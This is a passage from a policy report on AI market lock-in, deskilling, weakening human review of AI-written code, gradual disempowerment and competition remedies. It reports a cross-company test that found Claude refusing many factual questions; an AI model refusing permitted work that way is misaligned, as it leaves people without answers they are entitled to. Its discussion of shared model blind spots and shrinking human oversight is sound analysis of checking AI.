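Many businesses also pay to fine-tune a model, which means training it further on their own examples, and the provider may keep the result. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (Qian, Mehra and Liu, 2025) explains that providers of closed models keep the fine-tuned version on their own computers and charge the business for each use. A business that leaves loses that version but can keep its examples, which may have cost more than the training. Lawyers and engineers spent six months refining about 30,000 legal questions for the legal assistant CoCounsel, for example, and questions like these could be used to train another model. A business that fine-tunes an open-weight model can keep the fine-tuned model too.

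Documents and databases in a provider's cloud create a similar tie, because moving a large archive is slow and risky. This tie matters less when several clouds offer the same model. A business that uses Claude through Amazon may also be able to try another company's model without moving its files.

Staff habits probably do little to keep customers with one chatbot, because people use all of them by typing ordinary sentences. Habits matter more when employees have built their routines around one company's tools, and an employer may not want to retrain thousands of people at once. The American health department's plan to keep Claude without inviting other bids may be an early example.

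Volume contracts are the only tie described here that a customer cannot weaken with better software. For example, a company might promise to spend $3 million over three years in return for 20% off the list price. After a year, a rival offers an equivalent model at half the list price. The remaining $2 million would buy tokens with a list price of $2.5 million, which the rival would sell for $1.25 million. But the company owes the $2 million either way, so switching would bring its bill to $3.25 million. AI prices are falling so quickly that a three-year commitment can cost a customer more than buying without one, even at a good discount.

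Using several providers from the start weakens most of these ties. A company that already sends a tenth of its work to a second provider has tested that provider's model, approved its security and trained some staff. However, splitting the work may reduce the company's discounts. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, told investors in July 2026 that businesses need a choice of models and control of their own data (Millward, 2026, *Microsoft CEO Nadella Touts AI Model Choice, Resilience*). Microsoft stands to gain from that advice because it sells access to several companies' models.

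### When a provider gains from giving rivals worse service

Farrell and Klemperer point out that a company can exploit its customers through low quality as well as high prices. *The Inference Bottleneck* works out when an AI provider would give worse service to businesses that both buy its model and compete with its products. The provider might answer a rival's requests more slowly, limit how many the rival can send, or keep new features for its own application. Unlike a margin squeeze, these tactics don't depend on price.

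The model has a provider that sells access to its AI and runs its own application, developers who build competing applications on that AI, and consumers who choose between the applications. The provider first sets the access price and the quality of service each application will receive. Developers then decide whether to enter the market, how much to invest in their applications and what to charge.

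Giving a developer worse service pushes some consumers towards the provider's own application, but it may drive away a developer who pays for access. Suppose a provider earns $2,000 a month from selling access to a rival writing tool, and slowing the rival's service would win it customers worth $500 a month. If this raised the chance of the rival leaving by 10 percentage points, the expected loss would be $200 a month and the provider would gain $300 overall. If the rival could easily change models, the chance might rise by 40 points, and the expected loss of $800 would exceed the $500 gain.

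The paper's general condition for worse service to pay is:

α × m × S × (1 − S + s) > p × ρ × η ÷ q

The left side is the gain from winning consumers. It depends on how much the provider's service contributes to an application's quality (α), the profit margin on the provider's own application (m), that application's market share (S) and each rival's share (s). The right side is the access revenue at risk. It depends on the access price (p), the quality of service rivals receive (q), the chance that a rival enters or stays (ρ) and how strongly that chance responds to the quality of service (η).

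A provider has no incentive to degrade the service it sells to developers if it earns little from its own application, charges enough for access, or sells to developers who can leave easily. Routing software makes leaving easier, so it can protect even developers who never switch. According to the paper, Anthropic had little reason in April 2026 to degrade its service to protect its consumer chatbot, because about 80% of its revenue came from businesses and developers. It had more reason to do so in programming, where its Claude Code competes with tools such as Cursor that also run on Claude.

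A second version of the model has two periods, like Farrell and Klemperer's. The provider offers good service while developers are deciding what to build on, then lets it get worse once moving has become expensive. If a developer would earn $100,000 a year on another provider's model but would have to spend $30,000 to move, its current provider can reduce the developer's earnings to just above $70,000 without losing the developer.

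This model describes incentives and doesn't measure what any company does. It assumes a single provider, and the paper's author, Gaston Besanson, chose many of the values by judgement. Besanson ranks real companies and puts Google at the highest risk, with a quality gap of 0.27 on a scale from zero to one. But putting the paper's values for Google into its formula gives a gap of no more than about 0.08. The ranking depends heavily on how many products each company controls, which isn't in the formula.

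Researchers could measure the gap directly by sending identical requests through a provider's own application and through the access it sells to developers, and repeating this for months. They would still have to allow for differences with innocent causes, such as extra instructions built into the application.

### GitHub Copilot's new prices

Price rises are the most direct test of how firmly customers are tied to a provider. In June 2026 GitHub, the Microsoft-owned site where programmers store and share code, changed how it charged for Copilot, its AI programming assistant. GitHub (2026) said that a quick question and several hours of autonomous programming could cost a customer the same, and that it had been absorbing much of the growing cost. The monthly fees did not change, but each now bought a fixed amount of use at developers' token prices, so the $10 plan included $10 of use. Simple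 code suggestions remained unlimited.

The end of GitHub Copilot's flat-rate billing affected 4.7 million paying subscribers and caused an immediate backlash, according to Notebookcheck's *GitHub Copilot drops flat-rate billing and developers are not pleased*. Yet use of the service rose. GitHub's chief technology officer, Vladimir Fedorov, told staff that June was the company's best month ever, according to IT之家's *Copilot切换按量计费拉动需求，6月GitHub创史上最佳月度业绩* (2026). In October, Nadella said that the use of credits by GitHub's agent features had more than doubled (Millward, *Microsoft Q1 Earnings*, 2026).

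This shows that demand continued after the change, but not that customers were trapped. Fedorov gave no figures, and Nadella's figures measured use, not subscribers. If many light users left while a few companies ran far more agents, total use would still rise.

GitHub also phased in the increase for business customers. For example, a company on the $19 plan with a programmer who used $50 of tokens a month would have paid $19 before June. From June to August, GitHub included $30 of use instead of $19, so the company would have paid $39. Its bill would have reached $50 only in September. Nadella was reporting on July to September, so only one of those three months reflected the full increase.

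The subscription limits of 2026 are better evidence that customers can leave. The risk that they might was enough to make Anthropic drop several planned cuts to its allowances.

### Signs of pricing power

Large customers are mostly free to leave. Kahn reports that many of Anthropic's contracts let customers reduce or stop their use with little or no notice. A prospectus has to warn investors about such risks, so it may overstate how likely customers are to leave, but the warning is consistent with Anthropic's contracted revenue. In June 2026 the company had about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come, less than it took in during the second quarter alone. It is trying to secure longer commitments by offering cheaper tokens to businesses that sign multi-year contracts with minimum spending.

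Customers who have a right to leave may still find it impractical, and Anthropic shows some signs of pricing power. As noted earlier, its tokens cost businesses more than OpenAI's and bring in several times what they cost to serve. Customers might accept these prices because moving is difficult or because they think the models are better. OpenAI's models quickly overtook Anthropic's at Rippling, which suggests that quality and price mattered more there than the difficulty of moving. If so, Anthropic could keep charging more only while its models were better.

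In *A “Minority Report” on Antitrust Policy in the Generative AI Ecosystem*, the law professor Jonathan Barnett (2026) argues that the whole market is open. He focuses on deals between large technology companies and AI developers, which regulators fear could shut others out. Most of these deals are not exclusive. Microsoft was once OpenAI's only supplier of cloud computing, but in January 2025 it settled for a right to match other suppliers' offers, and in October it gave that up too. OpenAI has licensed ChatGPT to Apple and undercut Microsoft's AI products. Microsoft has also invested in OpenAI's competitors.

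Barnett also doubts that a market leader could stay ahead for long, because free open-weight models keep bringing in competitors. The main precedent is Android, the phone software that Google let other manufacturers use. Nokia's Symbian software fell from 37% of the market in early 2009 to 4% five years later.

These deals make it easier for customers to find an alternative, but not to switch to it. A customer whose cloud company offers ten models still has to rewrite its prompts to move from one to another. Android is also a mixed precedent. As Stucke and Ezrachi point out in *Antitrust & AI supply chains*, it displaced one leader, but Google and Apple have dominated phone software ever since. The paper also notes that Google still dominated internet search in 2024, despite the billions Microsoft had invested in Bing. People can change search engines in seconds for free, so a provider can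 evidently keep most of its customers even when switching is easy. Stucke and Ezrachi think it is much easier to keep a market open than to reopen one.

ChatGPT may come to resemble Google search. It had about 75% of the American chatbot market in December 2025, according to a figure Barnett cites. Businesses that buy tokens compare prices and run tests, but most people who use a free chatbot have little reason to do either. Barnett's argument is therefore stronger for the business market than for consumer chatbots.

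### Control without a price rise

A provider can withdraw a model that people rely on. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed the older GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users complained that they preferred the old model's manner, and within days OpenAI brought it back for paying subscribers. If GPT-4o had been an open-weight model, users could have switched to another company that offered it, but OpenAI had never released its parameters.

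A provider can change its terms during a contract, so customers who have locked in a price may still get less service. Some GitHub Copilot customers had paid for a year in advance, with an allowance counted in requests. GitHub let them keep the old system until the year was up, but from June it increased the number of requests that some models used up, so the same allowance covered less use. Customers could instead cancel for a partial refund, according to GitHub's documentation.

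Changes in a model's behaviour are harder to prove. In early 2026 developers complained that Claude Opus 4.6 had become worse, and some suspected Anthropic of moving computing power to newer models. Anthropic denied doing this deliberately. *The Inference Bottleneck* treats the episode as unresolved, because a temporary shortage of computing power or a change in what people were asking could have looked the same from outside. Customers who ran the same tests every week could at least have told whether the answers had changed.

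Finally, a provider can refuse to serve someone. In June 2025 the chief executive of Windsurf, which makes programming tools, said that Anthropic had cut off most of Windsurf's direct access to Claude with less than five days' notice. OpenAI was reportedly about to buy Windsurf at the time. Windsurf could still offer its customers other companies' models, but many programmers wanted Claude.

A provider can also have a good reason to refuse to sell a model. In April 2026 Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to about a dozen partners because of the model's hacking ability. The partners included Google and Microsoft, which compete with Anthropic, so it does not seem to have been trying to hold back rivals. But a bank outside the group could not buy the same protection, and switching providers would have helped only if another provider sold an equally capable model.

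## Who can still check the providers

Customers will leave a bad provider only if somebody can tell that it is bad, and a government can correct one only if officials can find out what happened and make their orders stick. This takes four abilities, and a society can lose any of them while keeping the others:

- Doing the task without AI. A doctor who relies on software to mark suspicious growths may find fewer alone, yet still recognise one when the software points to it.
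- Judging what AI produces. Programmers who could write a piece of code themselves may approve AI's version unread because there is too much of it.
- Investigating the company. The developers who thought Claude Opus 4.6 had become worse could test its answers, but only Anthropic could see whether it had moved computing power elsewhere.
- Enforcing a decision. Britain's High Court ruled in 2019 that bugs in Horizon, the Post Office's accounting software, could create false shortfalls in branch accounts. Six years later the Post Office was still paying Fujitsu to run it, because it had no replacement ready.

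Horizon isn't AI, but a tax office that ran on one company's model could end up in the same position.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* argues that people can keep meaningful influence without supervising every action or understanding every component, as long as their institutions can challenge decisions and change the arrangements. On that view, investigation and enforcement matter most. But enforcement still depends on people who know the work. For example, a court deciding whether a machine translation was negligent will need to ask a translator.

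### Doctors who worked with AI

The best-known evidence of a lost skill comes from four Polish clinics that introduced AI to help doctors spot adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, compared colonoscopies performed without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. According to Zhou's summary in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (2025), the 19 doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and in 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards. All 19 were experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each.

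AI may not have caused the whole fall. The two groups of patients differed somewhat, and the study did not report how long doctors spent looking. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), points out that the number of colonoscopies, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been busier. The doctors still found about as many advanced adenomas per patient as before. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found no other study with direct evidence that doctors lose skill this way.

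A newer trial points the other way. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows the share of patients in whom the doctors found a polyp of at least five millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
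|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group was significantly better or worse at the end than at the start.

Both studies could be right, because the Polish doctors were still using AI with other patients when researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may fade once doctors stop using AI. But neither study shows a skill falling and then recovering. The Norwegian researchers did not measure unaided work during the AI phase, and the Polish researchers did not follow their doctors through a period without AI.

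The experienced Norwegian doctors found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose any skill. The less experienced doctors gained about 17 months of practice between the first phase and the last, which could have hidden a decline. Three of them performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

Patients might be better off even if doctors' unaided skill did decline. In 44 randomised trials that Zhou cites, doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of patients when they used AI and 36.7% when they didn't. The loss of skill would matter when the software failed, or when a hospital wanted to know whether the software was still worth having. Zhou's hospital compared colonoscopies with and without AI for three months, found no significant difference and stopped using the system. It could make that comparison only because its doctors still did some colonoscopies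 without AI.

### Programmers who learn with AI

Unlike the doctors, who already had a skill to lose, beginners may never acquire it. This matters more if AI is also reducing the number of junior jobs.

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with a software library that none of them had used. Half had an AI assistant that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The AI group averaged 50% and the other group 67%, according to Techzine's *AI coding tools hinder skill development, research shows*. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors, the skill a person most needs to check AI's code. The AI group did not finish the tasks significantly faster. Anthropic, which sponsored the research, had no obvious commercial reason to want this result.

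Quiz scores varied widely with how people used the assistant. Four programmers who had it write all their code averaged 39%, while seven who asked it only about concepts averaged 65%. These groups are tiny. The programmers also chose their own approach, so those who asked about concepts may already have been better learners.

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in a larger set of experiments, which tested 1,222 people on fractions and reading. In the better controlled of the two fractions experiments, people who had just lost their AI assistant solved 71% of the final problems, compared with 77% for people who never had one. Those who said they had mostly asked the assistant for answers solved 65%, while those who had asked for hints or clarification did about as well as the people without AI.

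Finished work doesn't always show whether the person who submitted it can check it. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 computer science students build a simple game. Some used an AI agent that edited their code, and others used a chatbot that offered only short, generic examples. The students with the agent finished faster and made fewer mistakes but understood their own programs much less well. Among the agent users, novices submitted code as accurate as the experts' but understood less of it. An employer who looked only at the code could not have told which students were able to check it.

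These experiments tested people within an hour or two of using AI, so they provide little evidence about lasting damage. A programmer who scored 50% might learn the library properly the following week. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes the wider difficulty that controlled studies can measure learning only on a small scale, while companies' usage records cover millions of people but don't show what they learn.

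*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) comes closer to measuring skill over years. It followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming website, from 2018 to 2025. Users whose practice showed stronger signs of AI use improved more slowly, except those who had been on the rosters of elite student contests. The paper suggests that contests without AI select people who use it to practise more effectively and keep out those who use it instead of practising. People may also have turned to AI because they were already struggling to improve.

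### More code than people can read

People who still have the skill to check AI's work can also stop checking it. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief told them in June 2025 to double their output with AI. The study covered 196,212 pull requests (proposed changes to the company's code) from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end, AI had written about 90% of them.

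The number of changes grew 3.1-fold from early 2025, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold. People reviewed 68% of changes, down from 89%, while AI tools reviewed 84%, up from about 19%. Human reviewers left written comments on 21% of changes, down from about 39%.

Reviewers commented on more changes than before, but the number of changes that passed without a comment roughly quadrupled. For every 100 changes in the earlier period, about 39 drew a written comment and 61 did not. Later, there were 310 changes in the same length of time, of which about 65 drew a comment and 245 did not.

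The company did not have to undo a larger share of its changes, and AI-written changes did not lead to noticeably more bug fixes in the following two weeks. The AI reviewers may have been doing a good job. But He and colleagues warn that the company was unusually favourable to AI, and that these measures miss many defects and problems that make code harder to maintain. For example, these figures would not include a security flaw that nobody noticed for two years.

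Other evidence suggests the problem extends beyond one company. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most AI-assisted changes in open-source projects closed without explicit review. Contributors who did not own the code got approval faster, and with less scrutiny, than even core members of the project. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers needed 11.8% more rounds for AI-written code. A study by He and colleagues found no such increase, although AI-written changes took about 20% longer to get from first review to approval.

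A company can fix a shortage of reviewers by hiring more people or accepting fewer changes, which is much easier than rebuilding a profession. The shortage is harder to fix if the reviewers no longer understand the code. The students Balepur and colleagues studied struggled to explain programs they had handed in minutes earlier.

### What a low price adds

A provider could cause all of these effects while charging its full cost. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) tested whether a low price makes these effects worse. They had 124 people solve logic puzzles for 15 cents per solved puzzle. One group could buy hints from a simulated AI for 1.5 cents each, another could buy them for 2.7 cents, and a third could not get hints. People asked for an average of 6.7 hints at the lower price and 3.3 at the higher one. Everyone then solved puzzles without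 help. All three groups had become faster, but the group with the cheaper hints had improved least and the group without hints had improved most.

The evidence is weak. The differences in hint use and overall improvement would not pass the usual test of statistical significance, and the groups were equally accurate at the end. The evidence is stronger that the cheap-hint group was slower, taking 112 seconds per puzzle against 87 for the people who had paid more. Solving logic puzzles is also very different from professional work, but the result fits the idea that cheap help discourages practice.

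The software company in He and colleagues' study set no token limit on its AI tools, so an extra request cost a developer nothing, but each extra human review still took a colleague's time. Cheap AI can therefore increase the amount of work that needs checking without reducing the time a person needs for each check.

A low price also makes it harder to justify keeping people as a fallback. Suppose the office with four translators pays each of them $60,000 a year and considers keeping one in case the AI fails. If the AI costs $120,000 a year, keeping the translator raises the bill by half. If the AI costs $600, keeping the translator makes the bill about 100 times as high, which a manager would struggle to defend. Yet the office can afford the translator more easily in the second case, because replacing all four would save $239,400 a year instead of $120,000. The office might let the last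 translator go anyway, especially if it competes with offices that have already done so.

### Whether institutions need people's work

The same decision in thousands of offices could change how much influence people have over governments and companies. According to Kulveit and colleagues, institutions serve people partly because people can vote and choose what to buy, and partly because institutions need their work. A government needs workers who earn taxable wages and officials who carry out its orders, and a company needs employees. Because people can strike, resign or refuse, those in charge have to take some account of what they want.

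If AI does the work people do now, institutions can manage without those people. Suppose a government raises 60% of its revenue from taxes on wages. If it neglects schools and hospitals, people earn less and its revenue falls. If wages instead provide only 10% and AI companies provide 60%, the same neglect reduces revenue much less, while a dispute with an AI company could ruin the government. People can still vote, but the government risks less revenue by ignoring them between elections, and enforcing the law against its largest taxpayers becomes riskier.

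Kulveit and colleagues expect changes in the economy, politics and culture to reinforce one another until people can no longer reverse them. This can happen without any AI rebelling or any company breaking the law. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) adds that institutions that treat human judgement as slow and expensive hand more decisions to AI, so people get less practice at making them. Eventually, according to the paper, nobody can contest the result, even though voters and officials keep all their formal powers.

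The treatment of pensioners counts against this argument. They do little paid work, yet most democracies spend heavily on them, partly because they vote. One could reply that pensioners are protected by workers who have elderly parents and expect to grow old themselves, and that a society in which hardly anyone worked would be different. Even so, pensioners show that people can keep a good deal of influence without being economically necessary.

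*How to Count AIs* (2026) similarly argues that voters could use elections to keep AI out of critical sectors, or to require companies to train their models in different ways so that the models don't all end up with the same goals. This is a strong reply to the worry about entrenchment as long as governments can investigate companies and enforce the rules. A government would struggle to enforce a ban on AI in its tax offices, for example, if they could not work without it.

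Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that forecasts of gradual decline leave out resistance. Kulveit and colleagues describe many ways in which each loss of influence causes the next, but few in which people notice and push back. In Jedlička's view, the expectation of powerful AI could cause serious conflict long before the AI arrives. The criticism is fair, since people have often organised against technologies that threatened them. But expecting powerful AI can also make the loss of influence worse, as when students avoid a profession that AI might take over.

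*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* questions whether handing decisions to AI is bad, since people are often selfish and incompetent, and AI that reliably did what they wanted could give them more control. The essay also suggests that society could deal with problems as they appear, and offers a rough guess that gradual disempowerment is about ten times less likely than a catastrophe from misaligned AI or an extreme concentration of power. Much of the worry does disappear if the AI is reliable, but somebody other than its maker has to establish that. Dealing with problems as they appear also works only if people can still recognise and correct them.

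The link between work and influence is the part of Kulveit and colleagues' argument with the least evidence. AI has not yet replaced enough work in any country to test that link. The argument about a single institution rests on much weaker assumptions, because an agency can become unable to act against its supplier even if the rest of the economy doesn't change.

### Regulators, courts and journalists

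A regulator depends on a provider's tool if it can't do its job on time without it. A regulator that uses ChatGPT only to tidy its letters isn't dependent, because it could stop tomorrow. The danger is greatest if the only available tool comes from the company it is investigating.

The American health department, which regulates medical AI, is the clearest case so far of an authority moving towards depending on an AI provider. It planned to keep Claude without inviting other bids, but it also meant to hold a competition later, so officials evidently thought they could switch. Their position would be more awkward if they had to decide whether a medical product built on Claude was safe, particularly if they were using Claude to read the application.

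Courts have used AI carelessly without depending on it. In October 2025 two American federal judges, Julien Neals and Henry Wingate, told the chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee that members of their staff had used ChatGPT and Perplexity to help draft rulings that contained serious errors. Lawyers in the cases had noticed the errors, and the judges withdrew the rulings. The courts could still write rulings without AI, and the lawyers could still recognize invented precedents.

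Auditors and consultants have made similar mistakes. In 2025 Deloitte refunded part of its fee for an Australian government report on automated penalties for welfare recipients. Deloitte had used an OpenAI model for some of the work, and the report cited academic publications that did not exist. Christopher Rudge, a researcher at the University of Sydney, spotted the problem because he knew the field and had never heard of a book that the report attributed to a colleague. Deloitte and the department that paid for the report had both missed it.

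Journalists may also depend on AI companies for money. The Financial Times has licensed its articles to OpenAI since 2024, but it still verified OpenAI's unflattering accounts for 2025. A small local newspaper with one large AI contract might find it harder to publish such a story.

In all these cases, people outside the institution could still investigate and had a reason to. There seems to be no public example of an AI company using a regulator's dependence on it to escape an investigation. Such pressure would be hard to detect, though, because an official who decides not to start an investigation leaves little evidence.

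Confidentiality can be a problem even for investigators who don't depend on a provider's AI. An investigator who puts a company's documents into that company's chatbot might reveal to the company what the inquiry is about. Contracts can limit what the provider may see or keep, and running an open-weight model on the investigator's own computer avoids the problem.

### Checking with cheap AI

Low prices also help the people who check the providers. Suppose a small newspaper receives 100,000 pages of documents about a powerful company. At two minutes a page, one reporter would need about 3,300 hours to read them, or roughly two years. At 700 tokens a page, a model priced at $4 per million input tokens could process them all for $280. If it picked out 1,000 interesting pages, the reporter could read those in a week.

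The newspaper would hardly need a subsidy for this. Even if the full cost were five times the price, the bill would be $1,400, far less than two years' salary. Without an AI, a poor country's tax authority or a group of tenants investigating their landlord often couldn't get the reading done, so no professional loses work.

Some organisations already work this way. CalMatters, a non-profit newsroom in California, uses AI to transcribe legislative hearings and to alert reporters to patterns worth investigating. In its subscription tests, SemiAnalysis used AI companies' own products to examine the companies. Anyone with a few hundred dollars could repeat those tests, but most people would not know how to interpret the results.

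AI companies can also examine one another. In summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models and published the results. Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than Claude to help with simulated misuse, and OpenAI found that Claude refused to answer many factual questions that its own models attempted. Each company had a commercial reason to look for the other's faults, but the tests were voluntary and either company could refuse next time.

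Programmers can compare models without such an agreement. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), a study of what programmers write online, lists a set-up in which Claude writes code, OpenAI's Codex reviews it, and a third tool, Bugbot, sorts the problems. This works well if the models make different mistakes.

Suppose Claude makes ten errors in some code, and Codex reviews the code but misses a fifth of them at random, so two get through. If both models instead have the same blind spot for six of the ten, Codex misses all six and a fifth of the other four, so about seven get through. Adding more models with the same blind spot helps little, because at least six errors will remain.

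Language models do seem to share blind spots. Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 of them in 2025. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models from the same company tended to make more similar mistakes, but so did the most accurate models, even when they came from different companies. If that continues, a second AI opinion will become less independent as models improve, and only a person or a different kind of test will be able to catch the remaining errors.

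When models disagree, somebody has to decide which is right. A bilingual clerk can tell in seconds which of two AI translations is correct. An office with no bilingual staff can ask a third model or go with the majority answer, but neither method helps when most of the models are wrong.

Cheap AI also does little to help outsiders get a company's files. It can read 100,000 pages in an afternoon, but someone has to get them first, through a court, a regulator or a leak. The public learned what OpenAI spent in 2025 because a journalist obtained its accounts, and what Anthropic spent because American law requires any company that sells shares to the public to publish a prospectus.

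## Measures proposed and what each would cost

Governments could stop AI providers selling below cost, make it easier for customers to leave, keep alternatives available, or pay people to keep the skills needed to check the providers. Each approach would cost somebody money. A ban on selling below cost would not help translators whose work AI can do more cheaply even at a price that covers its full cost, so many of the proposals do not regulate prices.

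### Rules against below-cost prices

In the United States, the most direct change would be to drop the recoupment requirement. A rival would then have to prove only that a provider's price was below cost and harmed competition. The Democratic staff of a House antitrust subcommittee recommended this in 2020. Khan's 2017 article on Amazon went further and suggested presuming that a dominant platform's below-cost prices are predatory.

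EU law already requires no proof of recoupment, and neither does California's Unfair Practices Act. The act forbids companies from selling goods or services below cost in order to injure competitors, and it counts overheads as part of the cost. The San Francisco Bay Guardian, a free weekly newspaper, sued a rival weekly under the act for selling advertising below cost. In 2010 a state appeals court upheld an award of roughly $16 million and ruled that the Guardian did not have to prove recoupment. A small AI company might be able to bring a similar claim, though it would have to show that the larger company meant to harm it.

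A milder change would keep the recoupment requirement but let plaintiffs count more kinds of gain. If a company lost $5 billion on cheap AI but earned an extra $6 billion from its cloud business as a result, a court could treat the losses as recouped. Under Wansley and Weinstein's theory, courts could also count what early investors make by selling their shares. But the broader rule could wrongly treat ordinary promotions, such as a supermarket's free parking, as predatory.

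Courts could also count development costs, which Hemphill and Weiser's reading of the cigarette ruling would allow. The invented provider charges $4 per million tokens. It would have to charge $5 to cover its long-run average incremental cost, or $6 to cover its average total cost. The provider cannot know either figure at launch, so a court could calculate them from the sales forecast it had then. This would protect a company whose model a competitor unexpectedly overtook.

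The main objection to all these changes is that courts would sometimes punish companies for offering real bargains, and companies would raise prices to be safe. Poorer users would lose most, because a new charge of $5 a month is 0.1% of income for someone earning $5,000 a month but 5% for someone earning $100.

Legislators could limit the damage by applying the rules only to dominant companies and letting them count advertising and subscription revenue towards the cost of free accounts. On OpenAI's figures for 2025, its free chatbot would pass a test that covered only running costs but would probably fail one that also covered development costs, in which case some free users might lose access.

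Lawsuits may also come too late to help. Baer and Wheeler argue in *Too little, too late* that after-the-fact antitrust enforcement cannot keep pace with technology markets. Netscape had sold itself to AOL before the courts finished the case against Microsoft, and an AI model can be obsolete within months.

A disclosure rule would be cheaper. It could require large providers to report what they spend running their models for free users, for subscribers and for customers who pay by the token. Publicly traded companies already publish their total costs, but rarely in that much detail. American officials can also demand private figures. In January 2024 the FTC ordered five companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, to supply information about their investments and partnerships.

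Publishing detailed figures can backfire, though. In 1993 Denmark's competition authority began publishing the prices that individual concrete suppliers actually charged, hoping to encourage competition. Average prices rose 15% to 20% within a year, probably because each supplier could see whether the others were undercutting it. To avoid this, AI companies could report their costs to regulators in confidence, and the regulators could publish only broad figures after a delay.

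AI companies cannot lawfully solve the problem by agreeing to stop selling below cost, because that would be price fixing. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies argued that they had been trying to end ruinous price cutting, and the Supreme Court held that this was no defence. Agreements about matters other than price also carry legal risk. *For once, Big Tech agreed on something* (Euronews, 2026) reported a lawsuit over four AI companies' public agreement to slow down their technology for safety reasons, alleging that the agreement is an illegal pact to shortchange paying customers.

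### Making it easier to leave

Portability rules let customers take their data with them, and interoperability rules make competing products work together. Three EU laws already impose some of these rules, although legislators wrote them mainly for other services.

| Law | What it offers AI users | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| General Data Protection Regulation | People can take personal data they have provided, such as their side of a chatbot conversation | Probably what the chatbot has inferred about them |
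| Data Act, in application since September 2025 | Cloud customers can leave on two months' notice and take their data, and providers may not charge for switching from January 2027 | Providers' trade secrets, which may include a fine-tuned model |
| Digital Markets Act | Users of designated services get easier switching or a choice of rival products | AI assistants that don't belong to a designated service |

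The Data Act probably covers many AI services that businesses use through the cloud, but it defines covered services in terms of shared computing resources, which fits some chatbots awkwardly. The Act also lets providers charge a penalty for ending a contract early, so a company that had promised to spend $3 million over three years could take its files to a cheaper rival but might still owe most of the money.

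A law could require providers to export a chatbot's memory of a user in a common format, including what the chatbot has inferred. The main risk would be to privacy, because one file would contain years of personal details and a dishonest app could persuade people to hand it over. Providers could reduce that risk by checking the user's identity and warning them where the file is going.

#### How far the Digital Markets Act reaches

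The Digital Markets Act (DMA) imposes duties on "gatekeepers", large companies whose services other businesses rely on to reach customers. In April 2026, the European Commission's *Review of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* listed seven gatekeepers and 23 of their services, none of which was an AI assistant.

The act has a category for virtual assistants, but some commentators think that chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude fall outside it. Hausfeld's *Regulating artificial intelligence* explains that, under the act, a virtual assistant gives access to other services or controls devices, whereas a chatbot mainly answers questions itself. This objection gets weaker as chatbots become able to book taxis and send messages. ICLE adds that AI services could qualify as search engines or browsers, but that a company cannot become a gatekeeper through AI that fits none of the existing categories.

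The European Commission could have proposed generative AI as a new category but decided against it for now, according to Tech Policy Press' *What the EU's First Digital Markets Act Review Actually Changes*. The next compulsory review is due in 2029.

The Digital Markets Act does reach AI through other products. In July 2026 the European Commission told Google to let Android users choose a rival assistant, wake it by voice and have it act inside apps, as they can with Gemini. Stan (2026), in *EU forces Google to open Android under Digital Markets Act*, reports that 60% of EU users have Android. Google has until January 2027 to start sharing some search data with competitors and until July 2027 to make the Android changes, according to Telecompaper's *Google given a year to open up Android to other AI assistants*.

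In December, the European Commission's *Commission designates Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services under the Digital Markets Act* (2026) announced the first cloud gatekeepers, which have six months to comply. Compliance may make it easier for businesses to move their files to another cloud, but not to change models. The DMA's interoperability duty does not yet cover cloud services. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU competition chief promises more DMA and antitrust investigations*, reports that Teresa Ribera, the EU's competition chief, is considering extending the duty to them so that customers can more easily use several clouds at once.

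Google objects that giving outside assistants such deep access to phones would bypass security protections (Siddiqui, 2026, *Rival AI assistants could soon gain full access to Android features*). Google has a commercial reason to say this, but an assistant that can act inside a banking app could do real harm. The DMA allows security measures that are strictly necessary and proportionate, so Google could require rivals to pass the same checks as Gemini.

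European users may also have to wait longer for new products. The title of Euronews' *The EU’s DMA* (2026) mentions delayed features and unclear benefits, and Apple kept its AI features off European iPhones until 2025, partly blaming the DMA. The Commission replies that people have gained real choices. According to its review, more than 40 companies, mostly small or medium-sized, have built the new portability tools into their products. That is a modest number for a market of about 450 million people, but the duties had applied for only two years.

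#### Equal access for companies that build on a model

An equal-access rule would require a provider to give rivals the same speed, features and prices as its own application. Britain already has such a rule for broadband, which requires BT's network business to supply competing internet companies on the same terms as BT's own retail business.

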